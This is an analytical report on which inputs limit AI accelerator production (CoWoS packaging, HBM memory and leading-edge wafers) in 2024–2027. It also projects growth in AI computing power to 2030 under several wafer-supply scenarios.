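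### Packaging, then memory, in 2024 and 2025

The best evidence for those two years is Epoch AI's components dataset. It covers Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, and Epoch AI estimates how much of the world's advanced logic wafers, CoWoS packaging and HBM each of them used in every quarter. It leaves out other accelerator designers, such as Meta, Microsoft and Huawei, and all the host processors and network chips around the accelerators. The estimate has three steps:

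1. Epoch AI works out how many of each chip the four companies produced. It starts from sales and adjusts for production time, inventory and write-downs caused by export controls.
2. It converts those chips into wafers, packaging and memory, using each chip's specifications and assumed yields.
3. It compares the result with total supply in the same quarter and puts whatever is left over in a category called "Other".

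Total supply is hard to measure because the manufacturers publish little. In a separate analysis of 2025, Epoch AI estimated wafer supply by dividing TSMC's revenue from each node by an estimated wafer price, then scaling the result up to include other foundries. For CoWoS, it drew a straight line between press and analyst estimates of TSMC's capacity at the end of each year. For HBM, it used Micron's estimates of the market's total value, which were $18 billion for 2024 and $35 billion for 2025.

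The results show that packaging was the tightest constraint from late 2024 to early 2025, when the four companies used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output. TSMC then expanded CoWoS, and HBM became the main shortage. By the second half of 2025, the four companies were using almost all of the HBM supply. Logic wafers were a weaker constraint in both years, but Epoch AI expected them to become a more serious one as accelerators moved to 3nm.

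The four companies' spending on components followed the same pattern, rising from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025. HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the $30 billion increase. By the end of 2025, HBM made up about two-thirds of an accelerator's component cost.

This sequence is plausible, but its timing is uncertain because the change from packaging to memory took place within a few quarters, and Epoch AI says its quarterly estimates are less reliable than its annual totals. The four companies' share of HBM jumped in early 2025 partly because US export controls had cut off Chinese buyers, who had been stockpiling. The "Other" category had reached about 38% of HBM supply in the last quarter of 2024. Losing those buyers should have made HBM easier to get, so the shortage must have come from growth in US demand. Nvidia's B300, for example, has 288 GB of HBM, about twice as much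 as the H200.

Epoch AI's analysis of 2025 puts the four companies' share of CoWoS at over 90%, but Epoch AI says in the article introducing the dataset that they still took 80–85% after TSMC had expanded. It doesn't reconcile the two figures. One likely reason for the difference is that the higher figure covers the full year, including the early months when supply was tight, while the lower one seems to describe a later period.

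The months counted toward total supply could also matter. For the higher figure, Epoch AI counted CoWoS capacity from about November 2024 to November 2025, because packaging happens about eight weeks before sale, and got 580,000–625,000 wafers. The same capacity estimates give about 645,000 wafers for calendar 2025. Demand that fills 90% of the smaller total would fill 81–87% of the larger one.

AI accelerators are almost the only products that use CoWoS and HBM, so their designers would take most of the supply even in a glut. Neither percentage, then, shows by itself that packaging was short. But because their share is already high, designers can't get much more by outbidding other industries, as they could with wafers.

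### Three readings of 2026

In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues called wafer capacity "the dominant bottleneck" and said CoWoS packaging constraints were easing. In May, Epoch AI expected the memory shortage to last through 2027, with all three HBM makers effectively sold out.

These views differ mainly on the order of the constraints. Chiam and colleagues also described memory as the next biggest constraint, and warned that anyone who obtained more logic wafers would quickly have to find more HBM. Epoch AI expected wafers to become scarcer, but its data stop at the end of 2025, before most accelerators had moved to N3.

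The argument that wafers set the limit rests on that move, which came when TSMC had too little cleanroom space to expand quickly. Packaging lines are easier to add, and other companies can do some of the work. Nvidia had the packaging company Amkor package some H200s, and Amazon and Google have adopted Intel's EMIB packaging technology to different degrees.

The argument that memory sets the limit starts with how much silicon HBM uses. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a gigabyte of HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, and that HBM4 raises this to nearly four. Memory makers used to accept the higher wafer use because HBM was more profitable. In 2026 the price of ordinary memory rose so much that selling it became about as profitable as selling HBM, or more so. Accelerator designers therefore have to offer higher prices to get more HBM, and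 Chiam and colleagues expected these higher prices to appear mainly in 2027 contracts.

Weak sales of phones and PCs could free memory as well as logic wafers. If consumer shipments fell by 25%, they would release 27,690 million gigabits of ordinary memory, nearly 80% of 2026 HBM demand in Chiam and colleagues' model. But memory makers would have to switch the freed memory wafers to HBM, which needs three to four times as many per gigabit, so the gain would be only 20–26% of HBM demand, and less if they lacked equipment for stacking the dies. A 10% fall, at the mild end of the main forecast, would give 8–11%, and memory makers had probably already planned for it.

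Buyers' behaviour supports the view that memory sets the limit. Epoch AI reports that large customers offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, and even for the EUV machines those lines would use. Companies would be unlikely to make such offers if they could easily get enough memory. There is little public evidence of similar offers to TSMC, though TSMC has less need of the money.

TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* (2026), which is based on the first half of the year, argues that the limit has moved to HBM, and specifically to which memory makers Nvidia certifies. It cites TrendForce's estimate that CoWoS capacity will reach 120,000–140,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, and that the packaging shortfall will shrink from about 20% to about 10%.

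Certification does matter, because HBM that fails Nvidia's tests can't go into a Rubin. Nvidia wanted HBM4 to run at about 11 gigabits per second per pin, and in March Chiam and colleagues reported that memory makers were struggling to reach that speed with good yields, Micron most of all. In June, however, Nvidia certified three suppliers at once, which should have increased the supply it could use. How Nvidia divides its orders among them affects the memory makers' sales much more than it affects the number of Rubins. TechSoda also doesn't consider whether there are enough N3 wafers.

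### What TSMC has said is short

TSMC's statements support both the wafer and packaging explanations. In January Wei relayed a cloud company's message that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck", which Thompson took to mean that chips, rather than power, were the limit. The phrase could refer to logic wafers or packaging, since TSMC supplies both.

Asked in July about competition from Intel's EMIB-T, a newer version of EMIB, Wei told analysts that TSMC's packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth", according to TSMC. He therefore welcomed Intel's packaging as a way for TSMC to sell more wafers.

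That reasoning works only if packaging was limiting at least some customers. If every customer were waiting for wafers, more packaging from Intel would not let TSMC sell more wafers. Wei may have been thinking of later years, or of customers with unusually large packages. He also had a reason to sound relaxed about a competitor.

Later in the same call he said the gap between supply and demand in packaging was "bigger", without saying bigger than what. He then called the gap for wafers at 3nm and below "very big", and seemed about to compare it with the memory shortage before stopping himself.

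Later reports suggest that packaging was still tight in the autumn. 三立新聞網's *台積電CoWoS將漲價2成？* (2026) reported in late October that TSMC might raise CoWoS prices by up to 20%. It said packaging was taking longer because equipment was arriving late, and the largest packaging companies were so full that orders were going to smaller ones. AlphaSense's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings* (2026), a summary of the October call that gets some other details wrong, says TSMC has signed a deal with GlobalFoundries, another foundry, as part of its plans for back-end supply. Neither report shows that packaging was scarcer than wafers or HBM.

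### Why full order books don't identify the limit

Chen reported in September that 3nm, 2nm and CoWoS were all short. All three could have been short while only one limited output, partly because TSMC plans packaging around the wafers it expects to have. If it expects enough wafers for 1,000 accelerators a month and builds packaging for exactly 1,000, both lines will be full and customers will want more from both, but extra packaging would not increase output without more wafers.

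This also makes the reported packaging shortfall hard to interpret. If customers request packaging only for the wafers they have been promised, a 10% shortfall would delay some of those wafers, but it could be harmless if they request the amount they would want with plenty of wafers.

Buyers also order too much. A designer that needs parts for 100 accelerators, and expects each supplier to deliver only 80% of what it orders, will order parts for 125. Even if only memory is short, the wafer and packaging suppliers still receive orders for 25% more than the designer needs. The designer won't cancel the surplus wafers, because it might lose its place in the queue.

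A designer can draw on its stocks of dies or HBM for a while, which hides the timing of a shortage. The number of dies waiting for packaging would be the most useful figure, but companies don't publish it, so Epoch AI has to assume it for Nvidia and AMD. In its analysis of 2025, it assumed that half of the unfinished units were still bare dies, but it has also used about 30% for Nvidia.

### Evidence that would identify it

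Each kind of shortage leaves different parts waiting:

| Binding input | Logic dies | HBM stacks | Packaging lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | Used at once | Pile up | Some slots idle |
| HBM | Pile up | Used at once | Some slots idle |
| Packaging | Pile up | Pile up | Full |

If a company's stock of unused dies grew faster than its sales, that would show that wafers were not the limit at that moment, but the dies could be waiting for either packaging or memory. Stock that only keeps pace with sales is not evidence of a shortage, because a growing company needs more stock anyway.

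TSMC's inventory fell from 87 days' worth in the second quarter of 2026 to 82 in the third. According to 张, TSMC attributed the drop mainly to higher wafer shipments. This is only weak evidence that finished wafers were not piling up at TSMC, because the figure covers all of its products and would exclude dies that customers already own.

A better test is to see whether output rises after one input increases and the others stay the same. Several coming changes could serve as tests:

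- If Google moves TPUs to Intel's packaging and total TPU output rises without extra wafers, packaging was the limit.
- TSMC's new N3 factory in Tainan is due to open in the first half of 2027. If wafers are the limit, accelerator sales should rise about five or six months after it starts production, roughly in proportion to the extra wafers.
- If a memory maker adds HBM and Nvidia's sales rise as soon as the new stacks have gone through packaging, memory was the limit.

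Several inputs will probably increase at once, which makes the cause harder to identify. A designer's own records would make it easier, because its managers know which part each unfinished accelerator still needs. The limit may also differ between companies. On Chiam and colleagues' figures, a wafer yields about twice as many TPU v7s as Rubins, so Google needs far more packages, and possibly more memory, for the same number of wafers.

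### How many accelerators each input could support

A rough calculation can show whether any input is clearly the scarcest. It asks how many Rubins the year's supply would be enough for if all of it went to that one product. The supply figures come from different sources, and several are assumptions:

| Input | Supply in 2026 | Supply in 2027 | Rubins supported |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| N3 wafers for AI | 1.18 million | 1.92–2.06 million | 6.5–12 per wafer |
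| CoWoS wafers | 1.11–1.29 million | 1.44–2.16 million | 10–16 per wafer |
| HBM | 3.5–4.4 billion GB | 4.6–7.4 billion GB | 1 per 288 GB |

The wafer supply figures are the earlier estimates of N3 wafers for AI, with AI's share at 80–86% in 2027. SemiAnalysis's phone scenario implies the low conversion rate. The high rate comes from the estimate for a complete rack, which includes the host processors and switches that also use AI's N3 wafers.

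Epoch AI puts CoWoS packaging capacity at 65,000–75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025. If capacity grows steadily to TrendForce's figure of 120,000–140,000 by the end of 2026, it will average 92,500–107,500 a month that year. The low case for 2027 assumes no further growth, and the high case assumes that capacity reaches 220,000 a month by the end of the year. The 220,000 figure comes from an analysts' outlook reported in 三立新聞網's *2027年晶圓、封裝還會旺？* (2026). It may be too high, because it seems to include SoIC, TSMC's method for stacking dies, and the date it refers to is unclear.

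Rubin's two large dies and eight memory stacks cover about 2,400 mm², not counting gaps or chiplets. About 16 packages of that size fit on a wafer, by the formula used earlier for dies. If the real area is 3,300 mm², only about 10 fit.

**Memory.** Chiam and colleagues' comparison with consumer memory implies HBM demand of about 35 billion gigabits (4.4 billion gigabytes) in 2026. The high case assumes that memory makers meet all of this demand, and the low case assumes that they meet 80%. The growth of 30–70% in 2027 is also an assumption. Rubin and the B300 each have 288 GB of HBM.

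The calculation leaves out packages that fail during assembly. Including them would lower all three results by about the same proportion, because each failure wastes dies, memory and a packaging slot.

| Rubins supported, in millions | 2026 low | 2026 high | 2027 low | 2027 high |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| N3 wafers | 7.7 | 14.2 | 12.5 | 24.7 |
| CoWoS | 11.1 | 20.6 | 14.4 | 34.6 |
| HBM | 12.2 | 15.2 | 15.8 | 25.8 |
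| CoWoS left for N3 chips if N5 chips take a third | 7.4 | 13.8 | – | – |
| HBM left for N3 chips if N5 chips take a third | 8.1 | 10.1 | – | – |

Wafers are the scarcest input for 2026 in the first three rows, but those rows don't subtract the packaging and memory used by chips that need no N3 wafers. Blackwell, which SemiAnalysis expected to outsell Rubin that year, uses CoWoS and HBM but no N3 wafers. If chips made on N5 took a third of the packaging and memory, which is probably a modest assumption, the rest would be enough for about as many N3 accelerators as the wafers. Memory would then have the lowest midpoint, but the ranges would still overlap almost completely.

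Allowing for production time, by contrast, lowers the wafer row. A wafer has to enter the factory about four months before its dies reach packaging, so if wafer starts are spread evenly over each year, a third of the wafers packaged in one year come from the previous year's supply. The row for 2027 falls by 13–14%, to 10.9–21.2 million. The row for 2026 falls by more, because AI used few N3 wafers in 2025. If AI had used none that year, the 2026 row would fall by a third, to 5.1–9.4 million, and wafers would have the lowest midpoint instead of memory.

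So the ranking for 2026 depends on assumptions that nobody outside the companies can check. But as long as N5 chips used at least a third of the HBM, unlimited wafers could at most have doubled output of N3 accelerators across the ranges. The remaining memory was enough for at most 10.1 million Rubins, while the N3 wafers were enough for at least 5.1 million, even after allowing for production time. Moving a few wafers from phones to AI would still have helped if wafers were the limit. In SemiAnalysis's larger scenario, the extra 0.7 million Rubins would need about 5% more HBM and 3–6% more CoWoS wafers.

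### The outlook for 2027

In October TSMC said that supply would be tighter in 2027 than in 2026 because customers' demand was still growing, according to the Korean news site iNews24. Asian chip stocks were falling sharply that day over doubts about AI spending, so TSMC had a reason to stress demand. But it also said that it had taken customers' finances, data centre construction and power into account when it judged that demand exceeded supply.

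Supply can tighten even as wafer output grows. By the earlier estimates, TSMC's combined N3 and N2 output will rise by about 40%, from about 2.8 million wafers in 2026 to 4 million in 2027. If TSMC meant that the shortage would grow in proportion to supply, it must expect demand to grow even faster. That fits its forecast that AI accelerator revenue will grow by a mid-to-high 50s percentage a year from 2024 to 2029. TSMC can do little about the 2027 shortage by spending more now. In January it told investors that it would have to work "extremely hard" in 2026 and 2027 to narrow the gap, and Stratechery quotes Wei as saying that, until 2028, it was relying mainly on higher productivity.

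In the table, N3 wafers have the lowest range for 2027, but HBM is close behind and its growth rate is a guess. Memory would become scarcer if each accelerator used more of it. Chiam and colleagues expected the four-die Rubin Ultra to have about four times as much HBM as Rubin. The two-die version has half as many stacks as the four-die one, so it would have about twice as much HBM as Rubin, or 576 GB, if the stacks stay the same. If a quarter of the year's accelerators were two-die Rubin Ultras, the average HBM per accelerator would rise to 360 GB and the HBM range would fall to 12.6–20.6 million, with its upper end below that of the wafers.

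Packaging is the least likely of the three to be the main limit in 2027, even though it was still tight in late 2026. Its high case is well above those for wafers and memory, and the table leaves out EMIB and the work that TSMC's customers send to other packaging companies. Wafers have no comparable alternative supply that year, and AI companies will already have taken most of what they can from phones and PCs. Memory makers could convert more lines to HBM, but they need a better price to do so. A delay in packaging equipment could still change this ranking, especially for the largest packages.

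Accelerators need power and finished data centres only after they are made. A shortage of either limits how many accelerators are in use, but it reduces production only when buyers with chips in storage start to cut their orders. There was little sign of such cuts in 2026. In January Wei said TSMC had checked the supply of turbines, racks and cooling and found no problem, and its inspections of US sites in the autumn gave similar results. But Chiam and colleagues counted data centres and power among the major constraints, so some accelerators made in 2027 may have to wait for a building or a grid connection.

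## How fast AI computing power could grow if wafers were the limit

If wafers set the limit from 2027 to 2030, the computing power of each year's new AI chips could grow about 2.0- to 2.3-fold a year, compared with about 2.5-fold recently. Part of the recent growth came from AI companies taking wafers that would have gone to phones and PCs, and they will soon have taken most of those wafers. Future growth therefore depends mainly on how much more computation designers can get out of each wafer. By 2030, though, there may be enough wafers to make more chips than anyone can power or pay for.

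### Three sources of growth

The computing power that AI gains in a year has three factors:

**New computing power = leading-edge wafers × AI's share × computation per wafer**

"Leading-edge wafers" is the number all foundries make in the year for all customers. "AI's share" is the fraction of those wafers used for accelerators and their companion chips. "Computation per wafer" is the combined peak speed of the accelerators from an average AI wafer, so it rises with better designs, denser transistors and higher yields.

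Because the factors multiply, their growth rates do too. If the number of wafers grows 1.2-fold in a year, AI's share 1.1-fold and computation per wafer 1.5-fold, new computing power grows 1.2 × 1.1 × 1.5 = 1.98-fold.

### Why a rising share gives only temporary growth

Wafer output and computation per wafer have no fixed ceiling, but AI's share can't exceed 100%. Suppose that total capacity grows by 30% a year and that AI's share rises from 15% to 60% in three years, then stays there:

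| Year | Total wafers (invented) | AI's share | AI wafers | Growth in AI wafers |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 100 | 15% | 15 | – |
| 1 | 130 | 24% | 31 | 2.1-fold |
| 2 | 169 | 38% | 64 | 2.1-fold |
| 3 | 220 | 60% | 132 | 2.1-fold |
| 4 | 286 | 60% | 171 | 1.3-fold |
| 5 | 371 | 60% | 223 | 1.3-fold |

A fourfold rise over three years is 1.59-fold a year, and 1.59 × 1.3 gives the 2.1-fold annual growth in AI wafers. In year 4 that growth drops to 1.3-fold, even though factories are opening as fast as before. Extrapolating from the first three years would give 272 AI wafers in year 4 instead of 171.

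Raising AI accelerators' share of leading-edge wafers from 60% to 100% over another three years would add only 19% a year to growth in AI computing power, and it would leave no leading-edge wafers for phone and PC chips.

### The recent pace

In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. It had grown roughly sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 arrived just after ChatGPT. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown could also reflect a lull between product generations, since Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter.

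Epoch AI has also published several faster growth rates, which measure other things:

| Measure | Growth | Period |
|---|---:|---|
| Computing power of chips sold per quarter | 2.5-fold a year | Since 2024 |
| Newly installed computing power | 2.7-fold | 2025 compared with 2024 |
| Total installed computing power | 3-fold | During 2025 |
| OpenAI's computing power | about 4-fold a year | 2024 and 2025 |
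| Capacity to run AI agents | 4.6-fold | One year, published November 2026 |

The formula is best compared with the first two rows, because they measure new chips. OpenAI grew faster than the industry by getting a larger share of the world's accelerators, which is also a temporary source of growth. The last row measures useful work instead of peak speed. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* gives 2.6-fold growth in computing capacity for the same year, so newer chips were much better at running agents than their peak speeds suggest.

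### Computation per wafer

Published growth rates usually refer to chips, not wafers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months, while the number of chips in them grew 1.6-fold a year, so performance per chip must have grown nearly 1.6-fold a year. Performance per wafer grew more slowly, because newer chips contain more silicon.

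Nvidia's H100, from 2022, has one large die and does about 2 petaflops at 8 bits, the precision Epoch AI uses. Rubin has two dies and does about 17.5 petaflops. Performance per die therefore rose 4.4-fold in four years, or 1.45-fold a year. The gains from Blackwell to Rubin, described earlier, work out to 1.26-fold a year at 16 bits and 1.87-fold at 4 bits. Growth of 1.5-fold a year is a reasonable central assumption, with a range of 1.26 to 1.87.

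If computation per wafer rose 1.5-fold a year, computing power in the invented example would grow 3.1-fold a year while AI's share of wafers was rising and 1.95-fold a year afterwards. For computing power to keep growing 2.5-fold a year with a fixed share, designers would have to raise computation per wafer 1.92-fold every year, slightly more than the 4-bit rate.

The same arithmetic roughly explains the recent 2.5-fold growth. TSMC's combined N3 and N5 capacity has grown by about 25% a year. If computation per wafer grew 1.5-fold, AI's share must have risen by about a third each year (2.5 ÷ (1.25 × 1.5) = 1.33). At that rate, a share of 55% would reach 100% in about two years.

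### Wafers and EUV machines per gigawatt

AI companies often state their plans in gigawatts of data centre power. Dylan Patel, the head of SemiAnalysis, converted gigawatts into wafers and EUV machines in a March 2026 interview (*Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*). His calculation for Nvidia's Rubin goes as follows:

1. One gigawatt of Rubin systems needs about 55,000 N3 wafers, 6,000 N5 wafers and 170,000 memory wafers.
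2. Each N3 wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million passes. The N5 and memory wafers bring the total to about 2 million.
3. A machine exposes about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so it makes roughly 590,000 passes a year.
4. A gigawatt of new systems each year therefore takes about 3.5 machines.

Chipmakers already had 250 to 300 EUV machines. Patel expected ASML to add 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and about 100 a year by 2030, bringing the total to around 700. At 3.5 machines per gigawatt, that would be enough for 200 gigawatts of AI systems a year.

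This is an upper bound because it assumes every machine is used for AI, and none for phones, PCs or ordinary memory. It doesn't account for improvements in the machines or in chips after Rubin. Patel expected EUV supply to become the main limit by 2028 or 2029.

His wafer figure also gives an estimate of how many Rubins each wafer yields. Each Rubin draws up to 2.3 kilowatts, so a gigawatt can run at most 435,000 of them at full power, or about eight per N3 wafer. Cooling, networking and host processors also use power, which would lower that number. Eight is closer to the 6.5 implied by SemiAnalysis's phone scenario than to the 10 to 12 estimated from the rack's silicon, but the eight and the 6.5 both come from SemiAnalysis.

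ASML's plans have grown since March, and the 110 machines it may be able to make in 2028 already exceed what Patel expected for the end of the decade. In October the company said that its planned capacity would still fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028, and that it was looking into a further expansion (Nordqvist, 2026, *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*). But ASML has missed a capacity target before. It aimed to be able to make 90 EUV machines a year by 2025 (SemiAnalysis, *ASML & The Semiconductor Market In 2025 & 2030*), but its capacity for 2026 is only about 65.

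### Three scenarios to 2030

The scenarios below start in 2027, when most new accelerators will be on N3. By the earlier estimates, TSMC will make about 4 million N3 and N2 wafers that year. AI is assumed to get 2.2 million of them, nearly all on N3, and other customers 1.8 million. In the scenarios, other customers keep getting 1.8 million a year until 2030, so all the growth in wafer output goes to AI. Computation per wafer grows by a factor of 1.5 each year, and there is enough memory, packaging and power.

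In the **planned expansion** scenario, TSMC makes 5 million leading-edge wafers in 2028, as estimated earlier, and output then grows 20% a year as A14 joins N3 and N2. The 20% is a guess, because TSMC has published no capacity plan for 2029 or 2030. It is slightly below the 25% annual growth for N3 and N5 together.

**Faster expansion limited by EUV machines.** This scenario assumes TSMC has all the buildings it needs, so its output depends on how many EUV machines it can get. TD Cowen analyst Krish Sankar estimated that TSMC might get 38 of ASML's 88 machines in 2027, against its demand for about 45 (Lapedus 2026, *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production*). The scenario keeps that 43% share as ASML's output rises to 110 machines in 2028 and an assumed 130 in 2029. Each machine starts work the year after delivery, and three machines are enough for 10,000 wafers a month.

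**Added supply from Samsung and Intel.** In this scenario, TSMC expands as planned. Samsung, Intel and newer entrants add the equivalent of 65,000 TSMC wafers in 2027 and 360,000 in 2028 (the middle cases from earlier), and an assumed 900,000 in 2030. All of these wafers either go to AI or free up TSMC wafers for AI.

| | Planned expansion | Faster expansion | Planned, plus Samsung and Intel |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
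| Total wafers in 2027 | 4.0 million | 4.0 million | 4.1 million |
| Total wafers in 2030 | 7.2 million | 9.7 million | 8.1 million |
| AI wafers in 2030 | 5.4 million | 7.9 million | 6.3 million |
| AI's share in 2030 | 75% | 81% | 78% |
| Yearly growth in AI wafers | 1.35-fold | 1.53-fold | 1.40-fold |
| **Yearly growth in new computing power** | **2.0-fold** | **2.3-fold** | **2.1-fold** |
| New computing power in 2030, compared with 2027 | 8 times | 12 times | 9 times |

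At the recent pace of 2.5-fold a year, new computing power in 2030 would be 16 times the 2027 level. All three scenarios fall short, and growth slows within the period. Under planned expansion, it falls from 2.2-fold in 2028 to 1.9-fold in 2030 because AI's share rises less each year.

The figure of three machines per 10,000 monthly wafers is uncertain. The earlier middle case used 2.3, which would allow 11.4 million wafers in 2030. Patel's figures for machine speed and running time imply about 4.1, which would allow 8.1 million, only 13% more than planned expansion. Sankar's estimate supports the higher requirement. If TSMC wants 45 machines in 2027 to add roughly 100,000 wafers a month, it needs about 4.5 per 10,000, though some of those machines will be for developing A14.

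### The assumption that matters most

Computation per wafer affects the result more than the choice of scenario:

| Growth in computation per wafer | Planned expansion | Faster expansion | Planned, plus Samsung and Intel |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.26-fold a year | 1.7-fold | 1.9-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 1.5-fold a year | 2.0-fold | 2.3-fold | 2.1-fold |
| 1.87-fold a year | 2.5-fold | 2.9-fold | 2.6-fold |

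Over three years, using the highest rate instead of the lowest changes the result by a factor of 3.3. Going from planned to faster expansion changes it by a factor of less than 1.5.

The highest rate would be hard to sustain, because much of it came from faster 4-bit arithmetic and higher power draw. Designers can't keep doubling power, and many models lose accuracy below 4 bits. A14's small gain in density won't make up the difference, so growth is more likely to fall below the central range of 2.0- to 2.3-fold than to rise well above it.

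### Other published projections

According to TSMC, Wei told analysts in July that AI accelerator revenue would grow faster than the mid-to-high 50s percent a year the company had forecast in January, but he gave no new number. If revenue per wafer stayed the same, 57% revenue growth would mean 57% more AI wafers. With 1.5 times as much computation per wafer, computing power would grow 2.4-fold. That figure is probably too high, because rising prices and more expensive packaging also add to revenue.

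Patel's ceiling of 200 gigawatts a year by 2030 gives a similar rate. He estimated that the United States would add about 20 gigawatts of data centre capacity in 2026, so annual additions would have to grow 1.78-fold a year to reach the ceiling. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's power capacity tripled each year in 2024 and 2025 while its computing power grew about fourfold, which implies that computation per watt improved 1.33-fold a year. Together these give 2.4-fold growth a year. The calculation assigns every EUV machine to AI and leaves other countries out of the starting figure, both of which raise the result.

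Epoch AI was more optimistic about supply in *AI in 2030*, an older report for Google DeepMind. It extrapolated the computing power, electricity and data used for training and judged that the possible bottlenecks could probably be overcome. The shortages of memory and N3 wafers in 2026 don't refute this, because the report dealt with training, and a developer can enlarge its training runs by using a greater share of existing chips even if total production grows more slowly.

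### Whether power or money would run out first

At Patel's figure of 55,000 wafers per gigawatt, the 2.2 million AI wafers made in 2027 would be enough for about 40 gigawatts of new systems. The 5.4 million made in 2030 under planned expansion would be enough for nearly 100 gigawatts, and faster expansion would raise that to more than 140. Either amount could exceed the power draw of all the world's AI computing, which Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put at tens of gigawatts in July 2026.

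Patel thinks power is an easier problem to solve than chip supply, because a data centre takes less than a year to build (Amazon has done it in eight months) and a chip factory takes far longer. Developers who can't get a grid connection can install gas turbines on site. This argument is good for 2027 and 2028, when chip supply can't respond quickly, but weaker for 2030, because the industry would have to add several times as much power each year as it does now, and turbines also have long waiting lists.

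The cost would also be hard to meet. Patel puts a gigawatt of AI capacity at roughly $50 billion, so building 100 gigawatts a year would cost about $5 trillion annually, compared with the nearly $1 trillion he expected companies to invest in US data centres in 2026. In June, Epoch AI found that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to borrow, raise money from investors or draw on their savings. iNews24 reported that by October investors were worried about this shortfall, along with rising interest rates and calls to slow AI development.

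Demand was still growing quickly in late 2026. Epoch AI estimated in November that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. But two companies' growth is weak evidence about a $5 trillion market. Wafers could well be the limit only until about 2028, with power or finance limiting growth after that. In that case, the scenarios overstate growth in their last two years.

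### Using older nodes

If N3 and N2 are full, designers could make accelerators on older lines instead. The best candidate is N5, which Nvidia already uses for Blackwell. TSMC made about 2.2 million N5 wafers in 2025. Chips like Blackwell do 29–62% as much computation per unit of area as Rubin, so half of those wafers could provide as much computing power as 0.3–0.7 million N3 wafers. That would add 14–31% to AI's supply in 2027. This would be another one-time gain, and the actual increase would be smaller because AI already uses some of those wafers and TSMC is converting N5 lines to N3.

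The 7nm generation offers less. Patel's interviewer suggested that it might have as much capacity as N3, which he put at about 150,000 wafers a month. Nvidia's A100, a 7nm chip with one large die, counts as 0.32 of an H100 in Epoch AI's data, so a Rubin die has about 14 times the computing power of an A100 die. At that ratio, 1.8 million 7nm wafers a year would provide as much computing power as about 130,000 N3 wafers, or 6% of AI's supply in 2027.

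A new 7nm design would do better than the A100, which dates from 2020. Patel agreed that some later improvements would carry over, but argued that comparing peak speeds understates 7nm's disadvantage. Data moves at tens of terabytes per second within a chip, about one terabyte per second between chips in a rack, and about a tenth of that between racks. Running a model on more chips means spending more time moving data over the slower links. He said Blackwell had about 20 times Hopper's throughput on some large models at a given speed per user, though its peak speed is only two to three times as high.

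That example partly weakens his argument. Hopper and Blackwell are both made on the N5 family, so the 20-fold gain came from better design, networking and packaging rather than a newer node. Some of those improvements would also work at 7nm.

Electricity use is the stronger objection to older nodes. An A100 draws 400 watts and uses nearly five times as much electricity as Rubin for the same 8-bit computation. In April 2025 SemiAnalysis calculated that Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 did 2.6 times as much computation per watt as Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a modern system built on older technology. Older nodes therefore make sense only if wafers are scarce and power is plentiful, and by 2030 the opposite is more likely.

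### More efficient algorithms

Better algorithms could make a wafer shortage matter less by letting developers get the same result from fewer chips. They don't change the formula, which measures only the amount of computation. Gains can be large when developers design the model, software and chip together. Patel argues that several twofold improvements of this kind can combine into a hundredfold one, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why Hardware-Software Co-Design Is AI’s Real 100x*.

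So far, efficiency hasn't reduced demand for chips. Patel gives the example of GPT-5.4, which is far more capable than the original GPT-4 and cheaper to run. He estimates that the market for its output is probably worth more than $100 billion, compared with at most tens of billions for GPT-4. An H100 can now produce more and better text than it could three years ago, so customers will pay more for it. Some AI developers had signed two- to three-year contracts at up to $2.40 an hour for H100s that cost about $1.40 an hour to own and run.

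Those prices also reflect the shortage, so they don't prove that efficiency raises demand. Efficiency could instead lower demand if customers ran out of valuable new uses for AI. Until then, a developer that halves the cost of a task has good reason to run more than twice as many tasks, and will still want as many accelerators as it can get.
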